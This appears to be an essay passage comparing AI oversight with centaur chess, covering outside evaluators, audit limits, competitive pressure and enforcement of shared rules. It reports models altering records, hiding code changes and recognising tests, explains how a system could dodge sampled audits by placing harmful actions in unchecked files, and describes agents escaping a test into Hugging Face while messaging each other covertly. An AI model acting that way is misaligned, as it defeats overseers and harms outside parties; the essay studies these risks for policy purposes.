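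The public can check only part of this work. Anthropic removed most of what the evaluators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose the removals. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the October misalignment review, though it removed nothing from it.

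Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants every leading developer to give embedded outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and has committed Anthropic to doing so. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, one such evaluator, has too few staff and close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with banks does fail on authority, since a bank can't dismiss its regulator. But access is useful even without authority, because Anthropic discovered the January incident as a result of preparing transcripts for METR.

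Anthropic also has Claude review its risk assessment, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the result. A model may spot weak arguments that people miss, but its approval is poor evidence that the model is safe, because a model with something to hide would have a reason to approve the report.

### Where the comparison with games fails

A chess engine has no reason to deceive its user. Its mistakes come from the limits of its search, so a user who studies them can learn where to expect others. An AI agent with a goal of its own could deliberately make mistakes where nobody checks. On its alignment research blog, Anthropic describes test cases in which models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting for them.

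Researchers designed those scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often it happens in practice. In the four incidents where Claude reached real systems, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. But even a small chance of deception reduces how much an audit can establish. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the errors planted in a random sample of files. That rate applies to errors that occur at random, but a system that could tell which files reviewers examine closely might put all its harmful actions in other files. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

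Games also have clear scores. A centaur team that misused its engine lost, and it found out the same day. An overseer who prevents a disaster may never know, and a year without a disaster could mean that the safeguards worked, that the models weren't capable enough to cause one, or that the developers were lucky. METR's October review was largely an attempt to tell these explanations apart. Developers can count smaller incidents instead, but a rising count may only mean that they are searching harder.

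Speed is another difference. A chess engine moves only after its opponent does, and a scan can sit until a radiologist reads it, but an agent can take its next action before anyone has read the last one. A large team of agents can take thousands in that time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that they left messages for one another on an internal file service that was not meant for communication. A person watching only one agent might have missed what the group was doing.

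Overseers have some advantages that centaur chess players lacked. A centaur player had to accept the position on the board, while a developer can decide what a model may access, run the same task twice, or restart it from an earlier point. Engels and colleagues' results suggest that this freedom helps more than making the overseer slightly more capable, provided that developers choose setups where attacks are hard and detection is easy.

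### Whether competition will remove the overseer

Human partners contributed less and less to chess engines' play as the engines improved. Human oversight of AI development might decline too, because review takes time and a developer that skips it can move faster than its rivals. The time needed depends greatly on the kind of review. Suppose an agent takes one minute per step and a person needs ten minutes to approve one. Approving every step makes the work take eleven times as long, but approving a random 1% of steps adds only 10% to the original time. A stop button adds almost no time unless someone uses it.

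Competition should therefore eliminate step-by-step approval first, as seems to have happened, and leave the power to stop in place but make people reluctant to use it. OpenAI has paused some of its frontier work at least twice since the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that a developer can tolerate the disadvantage of pausing alone for a while. Each pause lasted two weeks or less and followed the company's own security failures, so they are weak evidence of how long a developer would wait while a rival caught up.

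Removing human oversight is also riskier than removing a human chess partner, where bad play only loses a game. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems can lead to lawsuits and a halt to training, so its developer has its own reasons to avoid such accidents. Competition is most dangerous when the harm falls mostly on other people or nobody can trace it back to the developer, because the developer then has less reason to prevent it.

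A rule that binds everyone can also preserve a human role. Engines would have taken over tournament chess if each player had been free to decide, but the ban applies to all players, so nobody is disadvantaged by obeying it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's similar argument that a company can lose ground by holding back alone, whereas under shared rules each company would know what its rivals had to do. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before exceeding agreed limits on capability, starting with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit or how a developer would pass the check.

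The argument is sound even though a leading company may benefit from rules that restrain its rivals. But the chess rule has the support of audiences, who want to see people play and would lose interest in a tournament that admitted engines. Most of an AI company's customers want a good result and won't notice whether anyone supervised the system that produced it, so pressure for an AI rule would have to come from people who might suffer the harm, many of whom aren't customers.

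### Who could enforce a common rule

FIDE can enforce its ban because players need its tournaments to win its titles and arbiters can watch the board. AI developers don't need permission from any comparable body, and much of what matters happens inside their own data centres. They could bind themselves by agreement. OpenAI says it will build voluntary standards with other leading developers, with or without government support, and will argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before a certain kind of frontier training run continues.

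A voluntary agreement can work while a few companies watch each other closely, but any of them can leave when it would benefit from leaving. Evaluators could make cheating easier to notice. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so assessing several competitors at once is practical, although METR couldn't compel a company that refused to take part.

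OpenAI (2026) names California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the legal requirements its practices must meet. These rules mainly make developers assess, document and report serious risks. They don't require a person to approve a model's actions or guarantee anyone outside the company the power to stop the model. The stop-button requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers particular high-risk uses and won't take effect before December 2027.

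A rule also needs penalties large enough to deter violations. Suppose skipping a safety review is worth $500 million to a developer and inspectors would catch one violation in four. The penalty then has to exceed $2 billion to make skipping unprofitable. California's law, as passed in 2025, allows at most $1 million per violation. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would exceed $2 billion only for a company with a turnover above about $67 billion. A power to halt training would deter developers more reliably than a fine, because a halt takes away the time they hoped to gain by skipping the review.

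National law may also replace state law with something weaker. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill by Anthropic that was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz thinks the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A single national rule is closer to the chess model only if it is at least as strict as the rules it replaces.

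The data centre is the closest equivalent to a tournament hall. Training the strongest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and so much electricity that a government could find most of the sites. Inspectors would then have to work out what the chips were doing, which is much harder than checking whether a player has a phone. They would also need the right to examine models that a company never sells, because a rule enforced only at the point of sale would not cover models used only inside the company.

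No national government can bind developers everywhere. The United States and China could each impose the same rule at home and let the other verify it, but their presidents have agreed in writing only on nuclear weapons, a dialogue and a channel for incidents. Until they agree on more, each government has to weigh the risk of an accident at home against the risk that the other country's developers will pull ahead, the same problem the companies face.
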